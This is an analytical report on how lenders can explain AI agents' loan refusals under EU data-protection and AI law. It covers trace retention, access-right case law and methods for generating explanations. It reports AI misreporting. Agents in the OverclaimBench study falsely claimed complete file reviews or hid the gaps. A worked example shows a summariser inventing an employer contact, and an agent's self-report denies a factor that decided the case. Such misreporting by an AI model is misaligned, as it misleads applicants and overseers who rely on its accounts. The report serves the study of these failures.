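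Anthropic now condenses more of its models' reasoning than it used to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, returned its full reasoning. For the Claude 4 models that followed, a smaller model summarised only the longest 5% or so of thought processes, according to a passage from Anthropic that a commenter quotes in *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. Now Anthropic returns a summary or nothing. AWS's *Extended thinking* also warns that the instructions to the summarising model may change, so two applicants whose cases produced the same reasoning a month apart could get different summaries, and the trace would not show why.

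The nearest thing to a measurement from a provider is OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. This suggests that a lender with no reasoning on file lacks useful evidence. But OpenAI was looking for misbehaviour, not the reason for refusing a loan, and it compared access to the reasoning with no access, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit a summary would keep.

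Researchers could measure that loss on models that return both the answer and the full reasoning, by summarising the reasoning and counting the facts that disappear. *When the Chain Breaks* found in March 2026 that DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral all returned raw reasoning to developers. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run, does too, though OpenAI doesn't offer this for the models it hosts. A lender that used a model that returns its raw reasoning would have the agent's full reasoning to work from, and much more text about each applicant to store and perhaps to hand over.

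### Keeping traces and deleting them

A full trace of the loan refusal contains a payslip, an employment contract and a credit file. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a controller may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as it needs them for its purposes. The article sets no period, so a lender has to choose one and justify it.

If the controller chooses a short retention period, applicants may ask too late. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023) accept that a controller can't supply data it has already deleted, for example under a retention policy. Once a request has arrived, however, the controller must not erase the data while dealing with the request, even if it normally stores them only briefly. An applicant can therefore get the trace's contents by writing as late as the last day before deletion, but not afterward.

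A controller probably still has to explain a decision after deleting the data behind it. Nothing in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests that deletion ends the duty. But a lender without the trace could summarize only its policy, which is not enough. So there is a good argument that explaining refusals is itself a purpose for which a lender needs to keep traces, at least for the period in which people commonly dispute a refusal.

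Article 12 of the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial regulation already requires. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for credit assessment.

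They will not resolve the conflict when they arrive. The six-month minimum applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 also does not require anyone to log an agent's reasoning. Its aims are to detect risks and to monitor how the system operates, and a log could serve both while recording little more than times, errors and outcomes. Navaie suggests in an article for the IAPP that one trace can satisfy both the AI Act and the GDPR, which is true if the trace is designed for both. A lender that logs only what the AI Act requires may have no record that explains a refusal.

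Six months may also be too short. Our applicant's contract ends on 30 April 2027. If she gets a new one, applies again in the summer and is refused again, she may want to know what happened the first time. A trace from 30 November, kept for exactly six months, would have been deleted at the end of May.

Navaie recommends different retention periods for different kinds of agent memory, with strict limits for short-lived working notes. A lender could similarly keep a trace's tool calls, the values the agent read, the reasoning and the decision for as long as disputes are likely, but delete the scanned payslip and contract much sooner, since the applicant still has her own copies. The lender could keep a hash of each deleted document, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file does, to confirm that a document she sends in later is the one the agent read. The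 lender would have to keep the version of the credit file that the agent read, because that file belongs to somebody else and changes over time.

Under Article 18 of the GDPR, the applicant can also require a controller to keep data it no longer needs if she needs the data for a legal claim. She would have to know that the trace exists and ask before the controller deletes it.

### Whether the reasoning is the applicant's personal data

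The right to a copy covers personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identifiable person. The payslip, the contract date and the phone debt obviously qualify. The sentence "Income not secure for the loan term" is harder to classify, because it is an assessment of those facts. Two judgments of the Court of Justice support different answers.

*YS and others* (C-141/12, 2014) concerned three people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands. They wanted to see the "minute", an internal note in which a case officer sets out an applicant's details and analyses the case under immigration law. The Court held that the details were personal data but the legal analysis was not, because it was at most information about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant's situation. It reasoned that an applicant could check and correct the facts but not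 the analysis, and that access to the analysis would serve the openness of public administration rather than privacy.

Three years later, in *Nowak* (C-434/16), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked for his marked script. This time the Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It reasoned that personal data can include opinions and assessments, as long as their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The examiner's comments assessed the candidate's performance and could affect his career. The Court didn't overrule *YS* but contrasted the two cases, because access to exam comments does serve the candidate's privacy.

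Like the Dutch case officer, an agent that applies a lending policy to an applicant works out what someone else's rules mean for one set of facts. A lender could therefore argue from *YS* that step 6 is the agent's own analysis and that the applicant is entitled only to the facts it mentions. Even then, she would see more than a general description, because facts about her are personal data wherever they appear in its reasoning. If the agent had written "unpaid phone debt", she could obtain those words and have them corrected.

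*Nowak* fits step 6 better, however. The sentence assesses how likely one person is to repay and led directly to the refusal of her loan, so its content, purpose and effect all relate to her. *CRIF* (C-487/21), from 2023, is closer still. The Court observed that personal data include information that results from processing, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness or of their ability or willingness to pay. That describes step 6 almost exactly, though the remark wasn't central to the case, which was about copies.

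Under *YS*, the lender may still be able to withhold other parts of the reasoning. A passage that only restates the lending policy, such as "a fixed-term contract must outlast the loan", isn't about the applicant, just as the exam questions in *Nowak* were not the candidate's data. No judgment settles whether sentences that interpret the policy with her case in mind are her data. The right of access probably covers guesses the agent abandoned, because the European Data Protection Board holds that a controller must provide even data that may be incorrect. If the agent speculated that her income had fallen because of an illness and then dropped the idea, she could see that speculation.

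In *Nowak*, the Court said that data in a marked exam could be inaccurate if, for example, the examiner's comments did not accurately record the examiner's evaluation. By analogy, an agent's written reasoning that did not match the actual basis for its decision would be inaccurate personal data, which people have a right to have corrected. No court appears to have applied this to a language model, and the applicant would first have to prove that the two differed.

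### What counts as a copy

If the reasoning is personal data, the person is entitled to a faithful copy of it, not a paraphrase. In *CRIF*, a man asked a credit agency for a copy of his data, including emails and database extracts, and the agency sent him a summary list. The Court held that a copy means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. The controller need not provide extracts from the documents containing the data, or the whole documents, unless they are essential for the person to exercise their rights effectively. Context may be essential when a controller has generated data from other data, or when an empty field reveals something about the person.

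This standard is stricter than the one in *YS*, where the Court accepted a full summary of the data in intelligible form under the law that preceded the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines still allow a compiled version if it includes all the information and doesn't alter it. For the loan refusal, the lender could copy the facts from steps 2 to 5 into a table. It should quote step 6 word for word, and probably show it alongside the contract date from step 4, since the judgement makes little sense without that date.

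Provider summaries raise no special difficulty, since they are readable text about the applicant in the lender's files. The encrypted reasoning is harder to deal with because the lender holds it and knows whom it is about but can't read it, and the applicant couldn't read a copy either. If the model's provider handles the data on the lender's behalf, it is a "processor" under the GDPR, and its contract with the lender must require it to help with access requests as far as possible. It is an open question whether this could ever require a provider to decrypt the reasoning.

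In the United Kingdom, people get only what a reasonable and proportionate search finds, so asking for everything may be unwise. The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) gives metadata as an example of the information of limited value that AI-generated requests sometimes seek. An applicant would do better to ask for the agent's reasoning and the facts it used than for every timestamp.

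### Other people's data and trade secrets

A trace can contain information about people other than the applicant. Her payslip may name a payroll clerk, and her credit file may name a former partner she shared an account with. The agent's instructions might include other borrowers' applications as worked examples. The instructions also contain the lending policy, which the lender may not want competitors to read.

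Under Article 15(4) of the GDPR, the right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others, and recital 63 includes trade secrets among these. According to the European Data Protection Board, a controller has to show that disclosure would do harm in the particular case, and should then black out the sensitive parts instead of refusing the whole request. The lender could remove the payroll clerk's name and send the rest of the payslip.

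In the same guidelines, the Board interpreted Article 15(4) as not applying to information about the processing, which includes the logic of an automated decision. That would have left controllers little room to withhold anything from the explanation. Two years later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice accepted that an explanation can also involve trade secrets or other people's data, so the Board's position now looks too strict. But the data protection authority or court that receives the material, rather than the controller, decides what to withhold after weighing the interests on both sides.

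The balancing has to happen case by case. Austrian law generally denied people access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because a member state can't fix the result of the balancing in advance. The result may be disclosure of all, some or none of the protected material, but the applicant must still receive some information. Information also doesn't qualify as a trade secret just because a business calls it one. Under EU law, it must actually be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have an owner who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

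Suppose version 12 of the lending policy requires a fixed-term contract to outlast the loan by three months. The lender might persuade an authority that the three-month figure is a trade secret. It would find it much harder to argue that the rule's existence is also a trade secret, because nobody can explain to the applicant why her contract led to a refusal without disclosing that the rule exists.

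It's less clear when a controller has to involve the authority. Taken literally, the judgment requires a lender to submit the protected material every time it withholds something on these grounds, which could send regulators more lending policies than they can review. A more workable reading is that the duty arises only once the applicant challenges the omission, as CK did. The Court was answering questions about a dispute already before a judge, which supports this reading, but its ruling doesn't limit the duty to challenged omissions.

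This procedure works poorly for hidden reasoning, because a lender can't submit text it can't read. The GDPR lets authorities demand information from processors as well as controllers, so an authority could ask the model's provider for the text, but that helps only if the text still exists. When a customer chooses not to have its data stored, OpenAI returns the reasoning to the customer in encrypted form. A lender that deletes it as useless may leave an authority nothing to examine, while one that keeps it is storing personal data it can't read in case a regulator someday asks a provider to decrypt it.

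## Methods for turning the record into plain language

The invented lender has about a month to turn its eight-step trace into a letter. Its software could fill in sentences that staff wrote in advance, or build sentences from a graph of where the data came from. A language model could also write the letter, working either from the numbers behind a credit score or from the whole trace. These methods differ mainly in how much freedom the software has over the wording. More freedom lets it describe things its designers didn't foresee, but also things that never happened.

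### Reason codes and templates

The simplest method needs only a few logged fields: the outcome, a code for the reason, and the values that belong in the sentence. Staff write one sentence for each code in advance. When the system refuses an application it logs a code, and the software looks up the matching sentence and fills in the blank:

> We refused your application because your employment contract ends on [date], before the last repayment is due.

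If the lender decides by fixed rules, the code comes from the rule the applicant failed. A scoring model has no such rules, so the lender has to find the reasons another way. For lenders that decline an application when a model's score crosses a threshold, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) derives the reasons by dividing the score among the applicant's details. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) describes a credit approval system designed by IBM, in which a neural network decides and a separate algorithm produces the explanation that goes into a text template. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) has a similar example, in which a refused customer sees a page that reads, "Some things in your loan application fall outside the acceptable range."

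A template can't produce a false statement about a phone call to an employer, because nobody wrote a sentence about one. The usual error is a plausible sentence written for a different case. For example, the lending agent wrote "Income not secure for the loan term". If the lender's list has a code for insufficient income but none for a contract that ends too soon, the software may choose the nearest match and tell the applicant that she earns too little. The €2,900 figure in the letter would be correct, but she might spend months looking for a better-paid job that is just as temporary.

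The lender could add a code for short contracts, but an agent that chooses its own steps will eventually refuse someone for a reason that has no code. Letting the agent pick the code would make the letter depend on the agent's own account of its decision.

### Text from a provenance graph

A provenance graph records where each piece of data came from and what happened to it. In the PROV standard, published by the web standards body W3C, the graph contains entities such as a payslip, activities such as fetching a credit file, and agents, which in PROV can be any person, organisation or software responsible for something. Each output links back to whatever produced or influenced it, so a program can trace a refusal back to the data.

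Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, generated explanations of credit card refusals and school allocations from such graphs. A credit agency and a local education authority helped to design the two scenarios. The work goes as follows:

1. A legal expert lists the explanations that the organisation must give, and writes an example sentence for each.
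2. An engineer designs patterns with gaps in them, such as "this electoral record came from this data provider". For each decision, the application logs the values that fill the gaps.
3. The engineer writes a query that starts at the decision and follows the links back to the data that a sentence needs.
4. The engineer turns the example sentence into a grammatical plan with variables in it. Conventional language software inserts the results of the query and produces the finished sentence.

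One of the resulting sentences states that a salary and a late payment affected the applicant's credit score, and gives the number of the record behind each. These numbers can be links. The same plan can produce "your credit score" for the applicant and "the borrower's credit score" for the bank's staff. Huynh and colleagues decided against using generative AI for this job because legally required explanations must be precise and not mislead, and generative models sometimes produce untrue statements.

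Huynh and colleagues estimate that the 12 sentences about school places took about two hours of engineering time each. The 34 sentences about credit cards took 6.5 hours each, partly because the team was still building the software. On 13 occasions the engineers had to revise earlier work, sometimes because the application had never logged a fact that a sentence needed. Eight people from the credit agency and four from a school admissions team were very positive about the results, but they were staff rather than refused applicants, and the decisions were simulated.

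Sentences that link facts to an AI agent's decisions need particularly careful wording. The query behind the sentence about the late payment collects every credit record from which the decision derived. In the loan example, a similar query would return the settled phone debt, because it was part of the model's input when it decided. A plan with the verb "affected" would then produce a sentence saying that the debt affected the refusal, which the trace doesn't establish. "Our agent read your credit file, which lists a settled phone debt" would be safe. The plan's designer has to choose this wording before anyone applies.

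The method also requires knowing in advance what kinds of entries the record will contain. If the agent searches the web for the applicant's employer and no pattern covers searches, the explanation will leave the search out. So provenance text is more likely to omit things than to invent them.

### Narratives from feature attributions

Some lending agents may call a conventional scoring model as a tool. The lender can then calculate feature attributions, which divide the score among the facts, or features, that went into it. The most widely used method, SHAP, measures how much the score changes when a fact is added and averages that change over all combinations of the other facts.

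Suppose that the invented lender did use a scoring model, and that it puts the chance of default at 20% for an average applicant. Given only our applicant's contract, it says 50%; given only her phone debt, 25%; and given both, 65%. In percentage points, the attributions are:

$$\text{contract} = \frac{(50-20)+(65-25)}{2} = 35 \qquad \text{debt} = \frac{(25-20)+(65-50)}{2} = 10$$

Together, the attributions account for the whole 45-point difference between the applicant and the average applicant. Few borrowers could use an attribution like "contract: +35", so researchers have language models turn the numbers into prose. The model receives the applicant's details, the most important attributions and instructions on style. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a refused applicant that a 48-month loan was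 the main problem, since approved applicants asked for around 18 months on average.

#### How researchers count the errors

A program can check a narrative like this against the table of numbers behind it. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) have a second language model read the narrative and extract three things about each fact: its rank in order of importance, its sign (whether it counted for or against the outcome), and its actual value. A program then compares these with the table. For each of the three, accuracy is the number of correct items divided by the number of items the narrative states.

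Suppose the table ranks our applicant's contract first, her income second and her debt third, with income in her favour and the other two against her. The narrative puts income first and the contract second, and presents her income as a reason for refusal. It gives her income correctly as €2,900 and her debt wrongly as €810, and gives no value for the contract. Rank accuracy is 1/3, because swapping two facts puts both in the wrong place. Sign accuracy is 2/3, and value accuracy is 1/2. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts a value that the narrative doesn't mention as correct, which would make value accuracy 2/3. The numbers from the two papers are therefore not quite comparable.

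The extracting model seems to make few mistakes of its own. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used it to check 60 narratives written from scrambled tables, and the check reported errors in all of them. It wrongly reported an error in only one of 53 correct narratives written by people. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions from a different model by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

#### What they found

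Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets. One dataset, German Credit, consists of loan applications from the 1970s. The results for its refusals were:

| Model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
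| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |

The models copied values fairly well. The errors of sign are more worrying, because 86% of them across the four datasets presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Many came from facts that sound bad but that the scoring model treated as good, such as having no checking account or a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these correctly. The same error could easily happen with our applicant's settled phone debt. A scoring model might count it in her favour, as evidence that she pays what she owes, while the language model writes that an old debt harmed her application.

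Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues provoked the same behaviour on purpose. They reversed every sign in the tables so that, for example, scoring goals appeared to reduce a football team's chance of an award. If the models had followed the tables, about 4% of the signs in the narratives should have matched the original direction. The actual figure was between 15% and 31%, depending on the model. The models seem to have corrected what looked like nonsense, which is a mistake when the task is to report how a scoring model behaved. A refused applicant may most need to know when the scoring model behaved oddly.

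Some of the models also made things up when the table contained no reason for the decision. In a third of the cases in the dataset on school students, the three most important facts all pointed towards passing, although the prediction was failure. In these cases, two of the models described past difficulties for students who had never failed a class. The models left out important facts less often. Even the two smallest models mentioned more than 90% of the three most important facts in the credit refusals.

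Because particular facts trigger the errors, some groups get worse explanations than others. GPT-4o mini tended to rank the checking account first regardless of the table's contents. That choice happened to be right more often for men, so the model identified the most important fact for 90% of men and 65% of women. The two most accurate models showed no such differences in accuracy between groups.

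Errors are also easier to repair when there is a table to compare the narrative against. He and Martens deliberately started with the worst of four batches, in which 30 of 100 narratives contained errors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plain list of the errors in each narrative and had it rewrite the text. After one revision, 6 narratives still contained errors, and after a second, 3 did. More elaborate feedback worked less well. When a separate call to the same model first turned the errors into detailed directions, 9 faulty narratives remained. When a further call also suggested ways to make the text flow, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

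All of these figures measure agreement with the attributions, which describe the score rather than the agent's decision. The agent may receive a score of 65%, disregard it and refuse the loan because of something in the lending policy. Even a perfectly accurate narrative about the score would then not explain the refusal.

### Summarising the whole trace

A language model can also write the letter from the trace itself. This method needs no list of codes, no graph and no scoring model, and it can describe steps that nobody foresaw. The crudest version gives the model the trace and asks for an explanation. A more careful version has six steps:

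1. Split the trace into parts that are short enough for the model to read closely. The loan trace is short enough already.
2. Extract claims, with one fact in each. "The contract ends on 30 April 2027" is one claim, and "the contract is fixed-term" is another.
3. Attach each claim to the logged event that supports it, and discard any claim that has none. The claim about the end date goes with step 4 of the trace, where the agent read the contract.
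4. Drop what does not concern the person, such as the model's version number or the name of a payroll clerk.
5. Merge claims that overlap. The applicant stated her income and her payslip showed the same amount, so one mention is enough.
6. Rewrite the remaining claims in plain words, addressed to her.

The closest tested equivalent is the system by Vineis and colleagues. A language model proposes claims with pointers to the trace, and ordinary code rejects any claim whose pointer leads nowhere or to the wrong kind of event. An optional further check tests whether the event supports the claim. The model that writes the final text receives only the resulting report, which also distinguishes what the agent treated as settled from what it had evidence for. If the lending agent behaved as though the employer would not renew the contract, a report that tracked this question could mark it as "ungrounded",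 since nothing in the trace bears on renewal.

Vineis and colleagues tested this method on agents that answered research questions. For 32 runs, a person built the same kind of report by hand from the trace. For an agent that, like the lending agent, alternates between reasoning and using tools, the automatic report captured 90% of the items in the handmade one. When the same language model wrote the whole report in one go, it captured 7.5%. Any discrepancy in an item, even a wrong pointer, counted as a failure, so most sentences in a direct summary could still be true. For two other agents, the method captured 84% and 64%. Human judges also rated the final explanations as more faithful and more complete when they were based on the method's reports.

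A direct request for a summary produced no usable text for 18.1% of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts. Some of these failures occurred because the longest inputs exceeded the limit of the free service the researchers used. A lender with a paid service and short traces would probably see fewer such failures.

Other researchers rely on instructions to the model. *GenMem* (2026) tells it not to invent tools, sources, calculations or evidence, and to mark a run as "low-evidence" if the record holds only a final answer. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) restricts the model to observable actions and edits, and tells it not to infer reasoning that it can't observe. These are sensible rules for an access summary. But *GenMem* also tells the model to report the "decisive steps" that most affected the answer, and these can't be determined from the trace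 alone. The model can only pick the step that looks decisive, which in the loan case would be the reading of the contract.

#### The draft for the refused applicant

The invented lender uses the six steps above, and its software produces this draft, with a number after each claim:

> Our AI agent used your income (1), your employment contract (2) and your credit file (3) to assess your application. It confirmed the end date of your contract with your employer (4). The contract ends in five months (5). We refused the loan because your income is not secure for the loan term (6).

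Claims 1 to 3 come from the agent's calls to its tools. Claims 5 and 6 come from its written reasoning, though the end date in the contract also supports claim 5. The summariser invented claim 4. The trace contains the employment contract, which states an end date, but no message to the employer.

A false claim can get past a step designed to catch it if the software rewrites the text after that step. "The employment contract confirms the end date" is true, and the software correctly matched it to step 4 of the trace. But after checking the claims against events, the software changed "employment contract" to "employer" in the final rewriting. This small change is alarming because the applicant will now believe that the lender has told her employer about the loan.

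The draft also leaves out the agent's note that she could afford the repayments on her current pay. She would have learned from it that her salary was not the issue, but the software dropped it because it was not a reason for refusal. The software also dropped, as a technical detail, the log entry showing that no person took part in the decision, although that entry bears directly on her right to ask for human intervention.

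### Measured errors in summaries

Nobody seems to have measured how often summaries of lending agents' traces contain mistakes like these. The closest evidence is about summaries of other long texts.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared summaries by people with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readers who didn't know which was which preferred the human summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence. Lenders can now choose newer models, which may do better. Still, anyone who approves letters by reading them could miss this problem, because a letter can flow well and still be less informative and less accurate.

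#### Omission

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that because summaries favour broad patterns, they first lose exact numbers, exceptions and edge cases. In a loan file, these details are often what the applicant needs. For example, "Credit history considered" is an equally fair summary of a file with one settled debt and a file with an unpaid debt.

The loss grows when software summarises in stages. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts each agent run from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then cuts each batch of 36 summaries to 10,000 tokens. The final text has about one token for every 180 in the original. That may be fine for finding trends across thousands of runs, but a single fact about one person is unlikely to remain in the summary.

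An omission is also hard to spot, because it leaves no false sentence to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by changing the source. They replace one fact, for example "three quarters" with "two thirds", leave the summary as it is, and measure how much less probable a language model now finds it:

$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$$

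Here $S$ is the summary, $X$ the original source, $X'$ the changed one, and $\ell$ the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. If the summary mentions the changed fact, the summary's probability should drop; otherwise it should change little. If the lender's software changed "settled" to "unpaid" in the credit file, the draft letter would remain about as probable, which suggests that the letter doesn't report the status of the debt.

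Given one summary that omits a fact and one that includes it, the method rates the one that omits it as more suspicious 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the best other method that Karkehabadi and colleagues tried achieved 64%. But the score also changes when a summary is reworded without changing its meaning, and correcting for this lowers the figure to between 59% and 62%. Someone also has to choose which facts to test, so a lender that doesn't think of the phone debt won't discover that its letters omit it.

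#### Invention

Liu and colleagues also broke the summaries into single claims and checked them against outside sources, using four methods. Human summaries scored higher on average than the models' with all four, by 0.04 to 0.13. For four of the five datasets, the models had been explicitly told not to add anything that was not in the source, so such an instruction evidently does not prevent every false claim. The models were weakest on claims that required them to combine or reason about information. Claim 4 in the lender's draft is roughly this type of mistake, since it results from restating what the agent did with a document.

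#### Overgeneralisation

A summary can also overgeneralise a true statement. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They checked whether the summaries turned statements about particular people into statements about a whole category, the past tense into the present, or descriptions into recommendations. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, while Claude models had the lowest rates. On articles that experts had also summarised, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

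Asking for accuracy did not help. When ChatGPT-4o summarized medical abstracts, the rate of broad conclusions was 45% with a plain request and 60% when the request warned against inaccuracies. Setting the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to 0 did help. It reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. These models are now old and were tested on scientific abstracts rather than loan files, so the percentages don't apply to lenders.

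The three changes also apply here. The agent judged one application on one day and wrote "Income not secure for the loan term". Claim 6 of the draft turns this judgement into a present fact about the applicant, that her income is not secure. A summariser that went further might write that people on fixed-term contracts do not qualify, which is a statement about a whole category. Or it might write that she should apply again once she has a permanent contract, which is advice that nobody has tested.

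*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a related problem in coding agents, whose software replaces their earlier history with a summary when the history gets too long. The summary restates the history in another voice and can change what appears settled. A lender's agent on a long case may also have worked from a summary of its own earlier steps. The software that writes the letter would then be summarising a summary, and "income may be insecure" in the original could reach the applicant as plain fact. One remedy is to label old statements as earlier claims that nobody has verified. In the letter, "our agent judged that your income was not secure" would serve the same purpose as claim 6 and be closer to the record.

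### General, personal and interactive explanations

The lender also has to decide how much of the letter should be about the applicant. A general explanation describes how the system treats everyone, for example that it compares income with repayments and checks that the income will last. Lawyers can approve it once, and it can't contain a false statement about her. But it is not enough for a solely automated refusal, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the specific result.

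An explanation that covers only the person's own case also has gaps. "Your contract ends in five months" explains little to someone who doesn't know that the lender wants income to last for the whole loan. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI*, argue that the GDPR calls for at least three kinds of explanation: descriptions of how the system works, mostly before a decision; causes of the decision, mostly afterwards; and justifications, at both stages. In the loan case, the cause might be the contract's end date, and the justification would be the policy that lets the lender refuse on that ground. The letter needs to include both so that the applicant can contest either one.

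The right content also depends on the reader. In a loan example in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), a loan officer gains confidence in a recommendation by looking at similar applicants whom the bank approved, while a refused applicant wants an explanation based on his own profile. Some explanations are easy to misread. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) describes a model that had predicted default for all 594 other past applicants with credit records averaging under 48 months. This pattern in the predictions is real, but the paper calls it a summary of the model, not a reproduction of it. A refused applicant with a short record would almost certainly take it as the reason for the refusal.

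An interactive explanation lets readers ask for more. *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* (Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani, 2021) argues for this approach because no fixed text suits everybody. A short text leaves out details that some readers need, and a long one buries them. The paper compares a complete explanation to hundreds of hours of footage from a bank's security camera, when an investigator needs only three seconds of it and the camera has no way to pick them out.

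Their alternative is an explanatory narrative that the reader builds by choosing what to look at next. They describe each step as a function:

$$p(D, E_t, i_t) = E_{t+1}$$

$D$ is everything there is to explain, $E_t$ is the explanation so far, and $i_t$ is what the reader does next. For our applicant, $E_0$ could be the letter. She selects "your credit file", and $E_1$ adds the entry for the phone debt, marked as settled. She then asks where that information came from, and $E_2$ adds the call to the credit database. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* built something similar on top of IBM's credit page, where customers can click on terms to open short overviews with more clickable terms.

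Sovrano and colleagues want readers to choose for themselves, because a second AI system that guessed what they needed would make automated choices that might also need explaining. They wrote this before chatbots were common, and a lender today could attach one to the letter. The chatbot could answer questions that no designer anticipated, but each answer would be a new summary, with the same risks of omission and invention as the first.

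The chatbot's answers depend on what it can read. If it has only the letter and the applicant asks whether the lender contacted her employer, it will probably say yes. If it has the trace, it can search the tool calls and find that the lender didn't. Even then, she has to know what to ask. The draft doesn't mention the old phone debt in her credit file, so she may never ask about it.

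## Asking the agent to report what it did and why

Instead of matching claims to the trace, the lender could ask the agent why it refused the loan. This self-report requires one more call to the model, which makes it the least expensive access summary to produce.

Suppose the applicant's request arrives three weeks after the refusal. The lender's software gives the trace to the model and asks for the reason. The model replies:

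> I read your payslip, your employment contract and your credit file. I refused the loan because your contract ends before the last repayment is due. The old phone debt did not affect my decision.

The tool calls in the trace confirm the first sentence, and the second matches the agent's written reasoning, but nothing in the trace supports the third. If the debt decided the case, as we supposed earlier, the second and third sentences are both false.

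### A report on the day and an answer weeks later

A language model keeps nothing from one run to the next. During the loan run, the model can draw on its internal states (the numbers it computes from each piece of text), including those that led to the refusal. A report written at the end of the run could in principle depend on them. Three weeks later, those states no longer exist. The model has only the trace and writes an explanation that fits it, much as an employee who had never seen the case would.

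The lender could partly get around this by replaying the run. If it had stored the complete text and could still use exactly the same model, the model would recompute nearly the same internal states, so a question added at the end would get about as good an answer as one asked on the day of the decision. But many providers hide the reasoning, so a lender often won't have the complete text, and the provider may also have replaced the model.

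In *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) are similarly wary of later answers, which they warn may reflect a revised judgement. To tell a dishonest report from a mistaken one, they look for evidence of what the model judged at the time. They accept only the original reasoning text as direct evidence and exclude provider summaries and after-the-fact explanations.

Models also tend to defend their own answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model that was shown its earlier answer tended to stick with it, but this bias almost disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model. Asking "why did you refuse?" may therefore produce a more one-sided defence than asking "why did this system refuse?", although the experiment tested whether the model changed its answers, not how it explained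 decisions.

If the provider has retired the model that made a decision, a newer model has to explain it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe what the internal states of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, represent. On one test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50 out of 100 at describing its own states. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 49, a much larger relative scored 34, and an unrelated model of the same size scored 21. A close successor might therefore explain an old model about as well as the old model could, while a replacement from another company probably would not. All of these models needed special training for the task, and describing internal states still falls short of explaining a refusal.

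### OverclaimBench

Agents often misreport what they did, even at the end of a run with the full record in front of them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) measured this with a test called OverclaimBench. The test counts a report as an overclaim if it says the agent did work that its own record contradicts, such as reading a file it never opened, regardless of the agent's intentions or the quality of its work.

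They gave twelve models five jobs, each of which involved reviewing a collection of 100 to 519 files:

- a security audit of a billing service
- a review of an infrastructure configuration
- a decision on whether to release payments software
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs
- a planning brief based on a software team's backlog

Every collection was small enough for each model to process in full. The instructions were neutral and asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

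To measure coverage, a program found the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. A file counted as read if at least one of these lines appeared in the result of a tool call by the agent or a subagent, which is a lenient standard. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the agent's report and the lists of read and unread files. It sorted the incomplete runs by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed a full review.

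Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of these, the agent falsely reported a full review, and in another 213 it didn't disclose that its review was incomplete. Reports were therefore misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

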